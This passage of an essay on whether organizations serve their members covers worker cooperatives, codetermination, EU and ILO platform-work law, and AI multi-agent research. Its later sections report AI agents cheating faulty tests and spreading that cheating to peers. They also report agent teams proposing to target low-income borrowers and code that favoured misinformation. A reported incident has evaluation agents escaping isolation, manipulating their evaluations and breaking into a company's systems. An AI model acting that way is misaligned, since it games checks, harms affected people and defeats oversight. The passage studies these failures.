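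| Child-welfare screener in Allegheny County | Good, and partly independent of the software | Considerable, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Disagreeing with the score was part of the job |

These conditions do little good separately. Taylor had the information, but without authority she could only pass it to people who had reasons to ignore it. A reviewer with full authority but no independent information can only guess when to use that authority. Someone with both may still keep quiet for fear of the consequences. Johnson (2023) reports that staff who sent the royal commission late submissions about Robodebt insisted on anonymity because they feared repercussions, even though the scheme had ended. Melissa Donnelly, who leads the main public-service union, says managers had used the code of conduct to silence people who raised concerns, and she wants stronger protection for whistleblowers.

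Giving front-line staff this much control is risky. A compliance officer with the power to cancel false debts could use it to cancel a friend's real debt, and 500 officers with a veto might each apply the law differently. One way to limit these risks is to let staff pause a decision but not reverse it, and have someone outside the program review the pause quickly. If an officer paused a hundred averaged debts for the same reason, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect the method.

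An official with such powers might still work for a system that does not serve its staff. If Taylor had been able to stop false debts, she could have avoided taking part in something she considered fraudulent, but recipients would have received most of the benefit. That power would not have given her any say over her own workload or pay.

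## What makes a system serve the people who work in it

Some systems do serve the people who work in them, despite the examples of ride-hailing drivers, content moderators and compliance officers. A law firm's partners do much of its legal work, and few people doubt that the firm gives weight to their interests. It may give very little weight to its cleaners' interests, although it needs their work too. Both groups are components of the firm, so that can't explain the difference. But the partners own the firm and vote on how to run it, and the cleaners do neither.

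Ownership is hard to arrange for most workers, so reformers have also tried giving them a say in decisions, information about how the system treats them, and legal rights. These mechanisms can help in two ways. They can add weight to workers' interests in the system's objective, or they can tighten the constraint, raising the minimum that the system must give its workers whether or not it cares about them. Suppose a company has three options:

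| | Profit | Worker welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 10 |
| Small improvement | 99 | 50 |
| Large improvement | 98 | 90 |

Suppose a company's current practice yields a profit of 100 and a welfare of 10. A small improvement would change these to 99 and 50, and a large one to 98 and 90. If a new law requires a welfare of at least 30, a company that cares only about profit will make the small improvement and stop there. A company that values a unit of welfare at 1/20 of a unit of profit will make the large one without any law, because 98 + 90/20 is more than 99 + 50/20 or 100 + 10/20. If the improvements cost ten times as much, so that profit falls to 90 or 80, the second company will keep its current practice, while the law will still force the first to improve. A legal minimum is therefore better for securing expensive improvements, but companies are more likely to find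 cheap ones that nobody thought to demand if they give welfare some weight.

### Cells and workers

A living body is a familiar example of parts that work for a whole. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry examined how things that once reproduced separately, such as single cells, came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Nearly all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilized egg and carry the same genes. A liver cell doesn't pass its genes to the animal's offspring directly, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of them.

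In biology, Hamilton's rule predicts that helping will evolve when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *c* is how much reproduction the helper loses, *b* is how much the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Between genetically identical cells *r* is 1, so even a fatal sacrifice can evolve if it helps the body reproduce enough. Between full siblings *r* is 1/2, and between unrelated coworkers it is about 0. A mutated cell can still multiply and harm the body, as in cancer, but bodies stop many such cells. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills others.

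People in organizations differ in all these respects. A driver can leave, work for a rival and raise a family whatever happens to the company, and the company can close the driver's account and still expand into more cities. Suppressing cheats is also more questionable among people, because drivers who agree to refuse trips together may look like cheats to the company when this may be their only way of getting a raise.

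Comparing people in an organization to cells in a body would do little to support the four-premise argument, even if people were more like cells. A body discards billions of blood and skin cells every day. Shared reproduction explains why cells work for the body, but it doesn't explain when an organization works for its workers.

### Ownership

In a worker cooperative, the workers own the firm, usually with one vote each. They elect the managers and decide what to do with the surplus. If they prefer safer machines to higher pay, they can tell the managers to buy the machines, and no outside owner loses money as a result.

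Cooperatives seem to survive at least as well as other firms. Gabriel Burdín (2014), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?*, followed firms in Uruguay and found that worker-managed ones were about 29% less likely to close in a given period, after accounting for differences such as size and industry. That figure may overstate the benefit of worker ownership, because founding a cooperative takes an unusually committed group.

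In *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (2006), however, John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that Italian cooperatives paid about 14% less than conventional firms. Pay also varied more in the cooperatives, but employment varied less, which suggests that members respond to bad years by cutting everyone's pay instead of dismissing people. A firm that cuts pay or gives up profit to keep its members employed places some value on their jobs.

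Job security alone may not make up for the lower pay, though. Suppose a conventional firm pays €2,000 a month and lays off one worker in ten in a bad year, while a cooperative pays €1,720 and lays off nobody. The conventional firm's workers still average €1,800, even if those laid off get nothing. The cooperative's members do better only if they particularly dislike risk or value something else about the firm, such as having a vote.

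Cooperatives are rare partly because they need capital. Workers who invest their savings in their employer can lose their savings and their jobs at once, and outside investors hesitate to fund a firm they can't control. Another problem, which Henry Hansmann emphasized in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), is that collective decisions become costly when the owners want different things. He thought this helped explain why worker ownership is most common where people do similar work, as in law firms.

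Some ride-hailing drivers, who do similar work, have started cooperatives of their own. The Drivers Cooperative launched an app in New York in 2021 and planned to take 15% of each fare. But a larger share of the fare doesn't help drivers much if they don't get enough trips. On a $20 trip, a driver gets $17 from a cooperative that takes 15% and $15 from a company that takes 25%. If the company offers two trips an hour and the cooperative offers one and a half, the driver earns $30 an hour with the company and $25.50 with the cooperative.

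A successful cooperative also has a reason to stop admitting members. Suppose ten members each take home $400 a day, and an eleventh driver would add $300 a day to the total. Admitting the driver as a member would reduce everyone's income to about $391, while hiring the driver as an employee for $200 a day would raise the ten members' income to $410 each. A cooperative that cares only about its members' income will hire the driver as an employee, and if it keeps making that choice, most of its workers may end up without a vote.

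Membership in a cooperative can protect workers when a business fails. When Fagor, the appliance maker in the Mondragon group of Basque cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013, the group found other jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's members. Employees of Fagor's foreign subsidiaries were not members and had no such claim on the group.

### Voice

Employees can also have a say without owning any of the company. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes codetermination, the German system that gives workers a say at two levels. Workers elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the company's executives. They elect a third of the board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where shareholders can break a tie. In workplaces with at least five employees, workers can also elect a works council, which has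 a right to decide jointly with management on matters such as working hours, employee monitoring and dismissal procedures.

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with this kind of power would turn a firm's assets into benefits for themselves and that investors would stop supplying capital. A German reform later made it possible to test both this prediction and the hopes of codetermination's supporters. Before the reform, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The reform kept this rule for existing stock corporations but dropped it for those founded on or after August 10, 1994, unless they grew past 500 employees.

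*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. It also compared limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect, to check that any difference wasn't due to age. Companies with worker directors paid comparable workers between 0.4% and 2.3% more, too little to distinguish from no effect, and the data rule out a gain above about 4%. These companies did not invest less and, if anything, had more capital per worker.

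Worker directors probably achieve little on pay because shareholders can outvote them. On a board of nine, three worker directors lose to six shareholder directors whenever the six agree. Their votes matter only if the shareholder directors split, for example four to two, because they can then join the two to form a majority of five. Jäger and Schoefer add that many European workplaces already involve workers informally, and that unions and labor laws may have solved some of the same problems. Worker directors may still have more influence than their share of the votes gives them. Many German boards reportedly decide unanimously, although this could mean either that worker directors persuade the others or that they seldom resist.

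In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in wages and larger gains in productivity. Firms and workers negotiate the form of representation, which mostly involves sharing information. This is good evidence that giving workers a modest say doesn't harm firms, but a modest say is far from enough to make firms put their workers first.

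Works councils may do more, because management can't act without them on some questions. The 1994 reform changed only the boards, so it can't show the councils' effect, but other research suggests that they protect jobs. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) combined German employment records with data on which plants had installed robots, and found that works councils made existing workers less likely to lose or leave their jobs during automation. *Worker Representatives* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2025) found that electing blue-collar representatives to works councils reduced involuntary job losses among the workers they represented but did not affect those workers' wages. Blue-collar workers care more about job security than white-collar workers do, so the councils seem to pass on what particular workers want, although people still looking for a job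 can't vote for them.

Workers might also improve the software that manages them. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper by Milanez, describes an experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected productivity and job quality. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

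Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite this experiment as evidence that consultation preserved productivity while improving jobs. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the participants judged the results themselves and nobody had to run a factory with the system. All three firms also had works councils, so managers were used to consulting workers. The experiment suggests that some improvements require small enough sacrifices for both sides to accept, and that workers can help find them. Whether managers adopt improvements that require larger sacrifices depends on what workers can do if managers ignore them. For this reason, Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over such systems, since workers who hear about software shortly before its installation have no real influence on it.

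### Information

The Oxford audit of Uber relied on records that British drivers could demand under data-protection law. Workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, had to collect their own. In 2020, Shipt was replacing its pay formula of $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value with one it did not publish. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker in Texas, began gathering colleagues' pay records, and the MIT researcher Dana Calacci built the Shipt Calculator to analyze them.

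Workers texted screenshots of their pay to the tool, which compared each payment with what the old formula would have given. An order worth $100 used to pay $12.50, so a worker who now got $10.50 had lost 16%. About 200 workers took part, and *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) reports that roughly four in ten were earning less under the new formula. The rest were not, so no one could have told the change's overall effect from a single worker's pay.

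The 200 were volunteers, and people who suspected a pay cut may have been more likely to join, so the proportion across all Shipt workers could be lower. The method also depended on knowing the old formula. A worker who joined after the change would have had nothing to compare their pay with. If the old formula had also been secret, the tool could have shown differences between workers but not whether any of them had lost money.

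Workers who overestimate their pay may stay in a job that is worse than their outside option, so an accurate audit tightens the participation constraint. It helps workers who have no better option only by giving them a reason to organize and evidence to use. Shipt's workers protested, but the company went ahead with the new pay formula.

### What the EU directive requires

Legal rights can raise the minimum even for people who have nowhere else to go. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organize paid work through apps or websites with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making. Its main rules on automated decisions are:

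| When | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| By the first working day, and before changes that affect working conditions | Tell workers what the software monitors, which main factors it uses and how much each one matters |
| Before introducing or substantially changing a system | Inform and consult the representatives of workers who count as employees |
| When suspending or closing an account | Have a human being make the decision, and give written reasons by the day it takes effect |
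| After a worker asks for a review | Reply in writing within two weeks |
| At least every two years | Evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part |

If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This comes close to giving them the information, authority and protection that Robodebt's compliance officers lacked. But the platform chooses and employs these staff, and the directive doesn't specify how much time they need. Someone who decides 400 suspensions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether a passenger's complaint is true.

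Other provisions would help workers bargain. Platforms must give them a private channel for contacting one another and may not monitor it, so drivers who now deal with the company individually could find one another. Workers can also have the platform send their data directly to someone else, which would make an audit like the Shipt one much easier.

The directive also affects who counts as an employee. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees generally have a right to a minimum wage and other protections that the self-employed lack. Many of the rules on software also cover self-employed workers, but the rights to an explanation and a review exclude those who count as business users under a separate EU regulation. These workers may have to rely on that regulation instead.

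### From the text to the workers

Most of these rights depend on national laws, which EU states had to pass by December 2, 2026. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed them. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that the other 23 states missed it. The fourth country seems to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds to the list. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

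Workers in the other states can still rely on older laws. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. But such a ruling can take years, and a rider who needs shifts next week may not be able to wait.

Workers can also lose their protection through subcontracting. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes it as a structural problem in German food delivery. Under the directive, states must give subcontracted workers the same level of protection, where appropriate by making the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable. Germany's upper house of parliament would go further and require platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labor would help. Sama's moderators in Nairobi, who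 were also subcontracted, spent years in court over whether Meta was their employer.

Those moderators are outside the EU, but a new treaty could cover workers like them. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which had campaigned for strong protections, the convention covers online tasks such as content moderation and data labelling as well as driving and delivery. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review of significant automated decisions against them, with appropriate human involvement. It also protects their right to organize and bargain collectively, whatever their employment status.

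Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, points out that the convention binds only the states that ratify it. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, so it probably won't do much for American and British drivers soon. A more detailed recommendation meant to accompany the convention is unfinished because the negotiators ran out of time.

Employees in ordinary workplaces have fewer specific protections against algorithmic management than platform workers, even though their employers increasingly use it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing law leaves gaps, since a system can comply with data-protection rules and still set unreasonable targets. The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. It had not proposed the act by the end of November 2026, but the responsible commissioner,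 Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to do so in early December. A proposal would only start the legislative process, and platform workers' experience suggests that employees could then wait years for enforceable rights.

### Which mechanisms add weight

The mechanisms fall roughly into place as follows:

| Mechanism | Adds weight to the objective? | Tightens the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker ownership | Yes, for members | Little need to |
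| A minority of board seats | A little, if shareholders listen | No, because shareholders can outvote workers |
| A works council's right to co-decide | Sometimes, through persuasion | Yes, on the matters it covers |
| Consultation | Only if managers choose to act on it | No |
| A worker-run pay audit | No | Yes, if workers can leave or organize |
| Legal rights | No | Yes, where states enforce them |

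Apart from ownership, most of what workers can realistically get is a tighter constraint on the system. This can matter a great deal, for example to a driver who keeps their account because a human had to check a complaint against them.

Employers object that these constraints are expensive. Stettes (2025), of the employer-funded German Economic Institute, argues in *Proliferation of works councils and the desire for interest representation* for deadlines that would speed up codetermination and reduce its indirect costs. If new software would save a factory €10,000 a week, six months of negotiation costs it €260,000. But Jäger and Schoefer find no sign that firms keep their workforces just below the size at which workers gain board seats, so firms don't seem to go far to avoid board representation, at least.

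Loss of flexibility is a more serious objection, since drivers value flexibility too. During the negotiations on the ILO convention, employers' representatives asked for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. Suppose passengers in a city need 50 hours of driving every hour, and driving pays $30 an hour. If 100 drivers log on, each spends half the time waiting and earns $15 an hour. If a law guarantees $20 for every hour logged on, and the platform doesn't raise fares or pay per trip, it can afford only 75 drivers. Those 75 earn a third more, and the other 25 can't work at that time.

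Something similar happened in New York City, which introduced a pay floor in 2019 that takes waiting time into account. Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Drivers who wanted to work then lost the chance to, and supporters of pay floors should admit this. Giving drivers reasons for a suspension or a private way to talk to each other doesn't limit when they can work, so the same objection doesn't apply to those measures.

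A drivers' cooperative would face the same choice between higher hourly pay and letting everyone log on whenever they like. Its members might disagree as much as Uber and its drivers do, and some would be outvoted. But the parent who can drive only at quiet times would have a vote on the rule, and the voters' own incomes would depend on the result.

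## Whether aligned parts make an aligned organization

Ownership, votes and legal rights change the rules of an organization. Another approach is to improve its parts, by hiring decent people and installing AI systems trained to behave well. This works only if good parts make a good whole. A cabinet of resolute ministers can still be irresolute, and an organization of aligned parts might likewise fail to be aligned. Researchers can now test this with teams of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), because they can run the same model alone and in a group.

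### Aligned with the operator or with everyone affected

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment (with a system's operator) from social alignment (with everyone it affects). In their example, Mark builds software that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It succeeds, but it also makes politics more polarized. If this dismays Mark, the software is not even directly aligned, because he gave it too narrow a version of what he wanted. If he finds out and carries on, software with the same behavior is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

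The two kinds of alignment differ when a system has externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. Social alignment requires weighing externalities as society would, but not removing all of them.

Korinek and Balwit also apply the idea to smaller groups. A company's AI system can be aligned with its workers, shareholders and suppliers taken together while it takes customers from a rival. These people all have an interest in the company's success, but if the company raises its profits by paying drivers less, the group as a whole may gain while the drivers lose. So a system aligned with a group that includes the workers may not serve the workers.

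It can also be unclear what a group wants. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method fully avoids such problems unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest holding AI systems to the judgments nearly everyone shares. For example, most people would agree that a driver shouldn't lose an account over a false complaint, but they may never agree on how to divide a fare.

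### The same model, alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. The model did each task both alone and as a team of agents with different roles. The researchers based ten of the tasks on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In each of these, the model wrote a consulting proposal for a client whose business goals conflicted with ethics. For the other two tasks, it wrote a program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

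In one consulting task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its data suggested that lower-income and minority customers were especially profitable because they often extended their loans or paid late fees. Working alone, the model refused to target them and proposed an ethical alternative with few details on how to reach the bank's goal. A team of agents proposed focusing on zip codes with household incomes below $45,000. Some of the agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan to prepare documents that would help the bank defend itself against regulators.

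The table gives the results for these two proposals and for one pair of runs on the news task:

| | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Bank proposal, business score out of 7 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Bank proposal, ethics score out of 7 | 7 | 2.5 |
| News program, views of the 50 recommended articles | 2.7 million | 4.1 million |
| News program, share of the 50 that were misinformation | 20% | 88% |

These are some of the more striking examples, but the teams also scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents on average. For the ten consulting tasks, AI graders scored ethics against the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a 7-point scale. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who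 didn't know which system had written a proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, although only one person rated each of the 74 proposals.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main reasons for the gap. The first was that a manager agent divided each task, and an agent that was only projecting revenue or searching the web seldom considered who might get hurt. Any ethical limit that the manager left out of an agent's instructions tended to disappear. In the news example, one agent wrote documentation that called for minimizing misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked an article higher the more misinformation it seemed to contain.

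The second reason was that agents with concerns failed to change what the others did. In the consulting teams, agents who were focused on their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical problems and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that would maximize misinformation. The colleague had developed a more balanced method but approved the strategy anyway.

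In the bank example, the team served its client better and the bank's borrowers worse, so direct alignment improved while social alignment declined. The news task is different because its instructions required the agents to keep misinformation below 5%, so a program that recommends 88% misinformation is also misaligned with its operator.

Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic situations, a model follows its developer's published standards when it works alone but not when it works as an organization. They do not claim that every model behaves this way, or that their scores measure ethics in general.

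Results for other models support that caution. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size on the news task. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the email format. Changing the consulting teams' structure made little difference, but adding even a few agents with instructions to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score, without a comparable gain for the client. Better agents therefore help, but testing them one at a time doesn't show how much they will help in a team.

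### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. The agent could accept the failure, report the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

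When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, but 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Even without an example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. The agents seem to have judged what was wanted more by what would be accepted than by the stated rule. Staff at Robodebt's department could have drawn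 a similar conclusion from managers who counted completed reviews.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that the record showed them how. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record gave the cheat no label, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it.

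Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

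Whether agents copied the cheat depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A team of such models may still not be safe, because a model that resists cheating in one setting may not resist in another. Vaid notes that in another study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task in Vaid's study involved programming, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. The results therefore show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it starts in real companies.

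### What carries over to teams that include people

Neither study included people, so they don't show how large these effects would be in a mixed team. But the mechanisms are familiar from human organizations. Dividing responsibility between two departments helped Robodebt's officials leave its legality to someone else. Colleen Taylor's warnings reached her managers but not the minister, much as the objecting agents' concerns didn't reach the final proposal. To explain why cheating spread, Vaid draws on research on human norms, which finds that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Such a habit could plausibly pass from people to AI agents and back, though neither study tested that.

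Adding people could still help. A nurse who follows a patient from admission to discharge may notice a problem that several specialized agents each miss. Employees can also resign or talk to a regulator. But a person with a narrow task and no access to the agents' messages would be in much the same position as the agent that projected revenue. A human reviewer would also need the information, authority and protection that many officials lack.

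These results matter for workers in particular. One of the consulting tasks with an especially wide gap asked for a plan to downsize a company, which put the client's own employees at risk. A human resources department could hire considerate people and use a model that gives considerate advice, and still produce a worse plan for employees than the model would have written alone.

These risks have also appeared outside experiments. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organized efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,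 to learn more about how the evaluation worked. We can't tell how much of this behavior came from the group rather than the individual agents without comparing it with how the same agents behave in isolation. But they would have had a hard time organizing it if they couldn't communicate.

Törnberg concludes that AI research should study the design of institutions as well as individual models. An institution needs collective capability, so that its agents can accomplish things together, and collective alignment, so that they stay within the purposes and limits people have set. It can have one without the other, and better communication may improve capability but damage alignment.

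Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and recording their judgments before they see one another's. Five reviewers who each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only once in 100,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but they may all miss it once in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Törnberg also wants people to keep authority over a group's goals and to answer to those the group affects. These proposals are hypotheses to test, since rules that work for people may not work for agents that anyone can copy or replace.

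### Agents made of agents

Shen and Vaid's results concern particular tasks. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, wants a general theory of how a whole relates to its parts when both are agents. He calls this hierarchical agency in his conversation with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Corporations, for example, consist of departments, which consist of people, and one can even describe a person as a collection of competing desires. Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as an agent.

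Game theory describes how agents at the same level, such as two companies or two countries, deal with one another. Kulveit thinks we have no equally good theory of how a company and its employees relate. Voting theory covers part of this by describing how members' preferences combine into a result. But the result is usually a decision or a contract, which has no goals of its own, whereas a company can want its employees to be more loyal and take steps to make them so. Kulveit would like a theory that can describe this influence and be applied again when the company joins a larger group.

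Kulveit's example of what can go wrong is a cult. Its members approve of what they do and share its goals, so by the usual measures their preferences are satisfied. Yet the cult seems to have taken away part of their ability to act for themselves. He contrasts this with a well-functioning family, where belonging can make each member more capable. The same distinction applies to companies that work hard to make their staff identify with them. A good theory would explain when such a company resembles the family and when it resembles the cult.

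Kulveit also thinks a theory of this kind would help with AI systems that receive conflicting instructions. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Most people saw this as a blatant failure of alignment. Kulveit points out that Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging, and that the journalist probably wanted a good story and got one. When the people giving instructions want different things, almost any behavior will be aligned with what some of them want.

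### When joining benefits every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, formally model agents made of other agents. They designed the model for competing tendencies inside a neural network, but it can describe any group that fits its assumptions.

In the model, an agent is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. An agent tends to bring about the outcomes it considers likely, so the model treats those as the outcomes the agent wants. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. An outcome with a probability of 90% is worth −0.105 and one with a probability of 3% is worth −3.507, where numbers closer to zero are better. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because training a language model amounts to maximizing it.

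A logarithmic pool combines the members into one agent. For two members with weights *a* and *b* that add up to 1, the pool gives outcome *o* the probability

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)ᵃ × *P*₂(*o*)ᵇ / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With more members, each contributes a similar factor. The welfare gap is the change in a member's expected welfare when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities instead of the member's own:

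welfare gap of member *i* = sum of *P*(*o*) × ln *P*ᵢ(*o*) − sum of *P*ᵢ(*o*) × ln *P*ᵢ(*o*).

If the gap is positive, the member gains by joining.

When there are only two outcomes, two members who assign them different probabilities can never both gain. Suppose one gives outcome A a probability of 60% and the other gives it 90%. The pooled probability always falls between the members' own, and with equal weights it is 79%. Both members consider A more likely, so both want its probability to rise, but pooling raises it only from the first member's 60% and lowers it from the second's 90%. For both to gain, the member who gives A the lower probability would have to favor A while the other favored B, which is impossible.

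With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Imagine two managers who run a ride-hailing company together. The company can add a night service, add an airport service or stay as it is. The table shows two versions of the case, both with equal weights:

| | Mostly agreed | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| First manager (night, airport, no change) | 0.07, 0.03, 0.90 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Second manager | 0.03, 0.07, 0.90 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
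| The pool | 0.046, 0.046, 0.908 | 0.222, 0.222, 0.556 |
| Each manager's expected welfare alone | −0.386 | −0.943 |
| Each manager's expected welfare in the pool | −0.381 | −1.100 |

In the first version, each manager's expected welfare alone is 0.07 × ln 0.07 + 0.03 × ln 0.03 + 0.90 × ln 0.90 = −0.386. Pooling makes each manager's preferred new service less likely but the choice they agree on more likely. Both gain slightly because the pool is more predictable than either manager alone. In the second version, the managers disagree so much that the pool is less predictable, and both lose.

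The method of combining members matters too. A linear pool takes the ordinary average of their probabilities, which is like drawing lots to decide whose plan to follow. In the first version, it would leave both managers at −0.403, worse than acting alone. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off.

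Two other theorems apply more directly to organizations. One is that some sets of members are so incompatible that no choice of weights lets them all gain. The other is that a member made up of smaller agents can gain from joining while one of those agents loses. In a company, for example, a department may benefit from a merger that harms some of its staff.

### What the model leaves out

The model takes the members' weights as given, so it leaves out the power to set them, which can decide who benefits. If the first manager in the mostly agreed case had 90% of the weight, that manager would still gain, with an expected welfare of −0.382. The second manager's expected welfare would fall to −0.408, and that manager would be better off alone.

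The model also leaves out exit. It compares being in the pool with acting on one's own probabilities, as if a driver who left a ride-hailing company could run a dispatch system alone. The driver would actually get the outside option. Even as a comparison with acting alone, the baseline is rather low. In the mostly agreed case, a manager who could guarantee that the company stayed as it was would have a welfare of −0.105, far better than −0.386 or −0.381.

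The most serious limitation for our purposes is that the main theorems derive an agent's welfare from its aims. Under this assumption, the model can't represent a hospital intern whose devotion wears her out, because whatever advances her aims also benefits her. A cult would also look harmless, because every welfare gap is zero once every member wants exactly what the cult wants. The general definition allows an agent's welfare to differ from its aims, so an extension of the model could perhaps describe such cases.

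The pool also can't go against all of its members. If every member gives one outcome a higher probability than another, the pooled probability is higher too. A real organization may go against all of its members, like the panel that suspended a driver whom all three reviewers wanted to keep. The model describes one way of combining agents, and many companies use others.

### Whether organizations are agents at all

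Some critics think modeling organizations as agents is a mistake. Understanding Society's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) argues that people are reasonably consistent over time, whereas an organization's actions come from departments and officers who disagree. An organization may pursue two policies that undermine each other, or change its goals quickly when the balance of power among its factions shifts. If so, it may have no stable objective for its members to be aligned with.

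The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling held that most organizations are "simply legal fictions" and that a corporation is really a set of contracts among individuals, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation* (2025) recounts. On that view, asking whether a company is aligned means asking how its contracts work out for the people who sign them.

*The Macroagent Ontology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more moderate position, classing teams and companies as systems that contain agents and pursue goals but usually aren't agents themselves. It expresses doubt about finding one theory that works at every scale. It also rejects the idea that a company's goal must be a weighted sum of its members' values, since companies often pursue profit with fewer ethical limits than most of their employees would. It proposes describing such a system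 by its members, the information they share and the rules for how they interact. In a ride-hailing company, the shared information includes trip records and ratings, and the rules include the dispatch formula and the grounds for closing an account.

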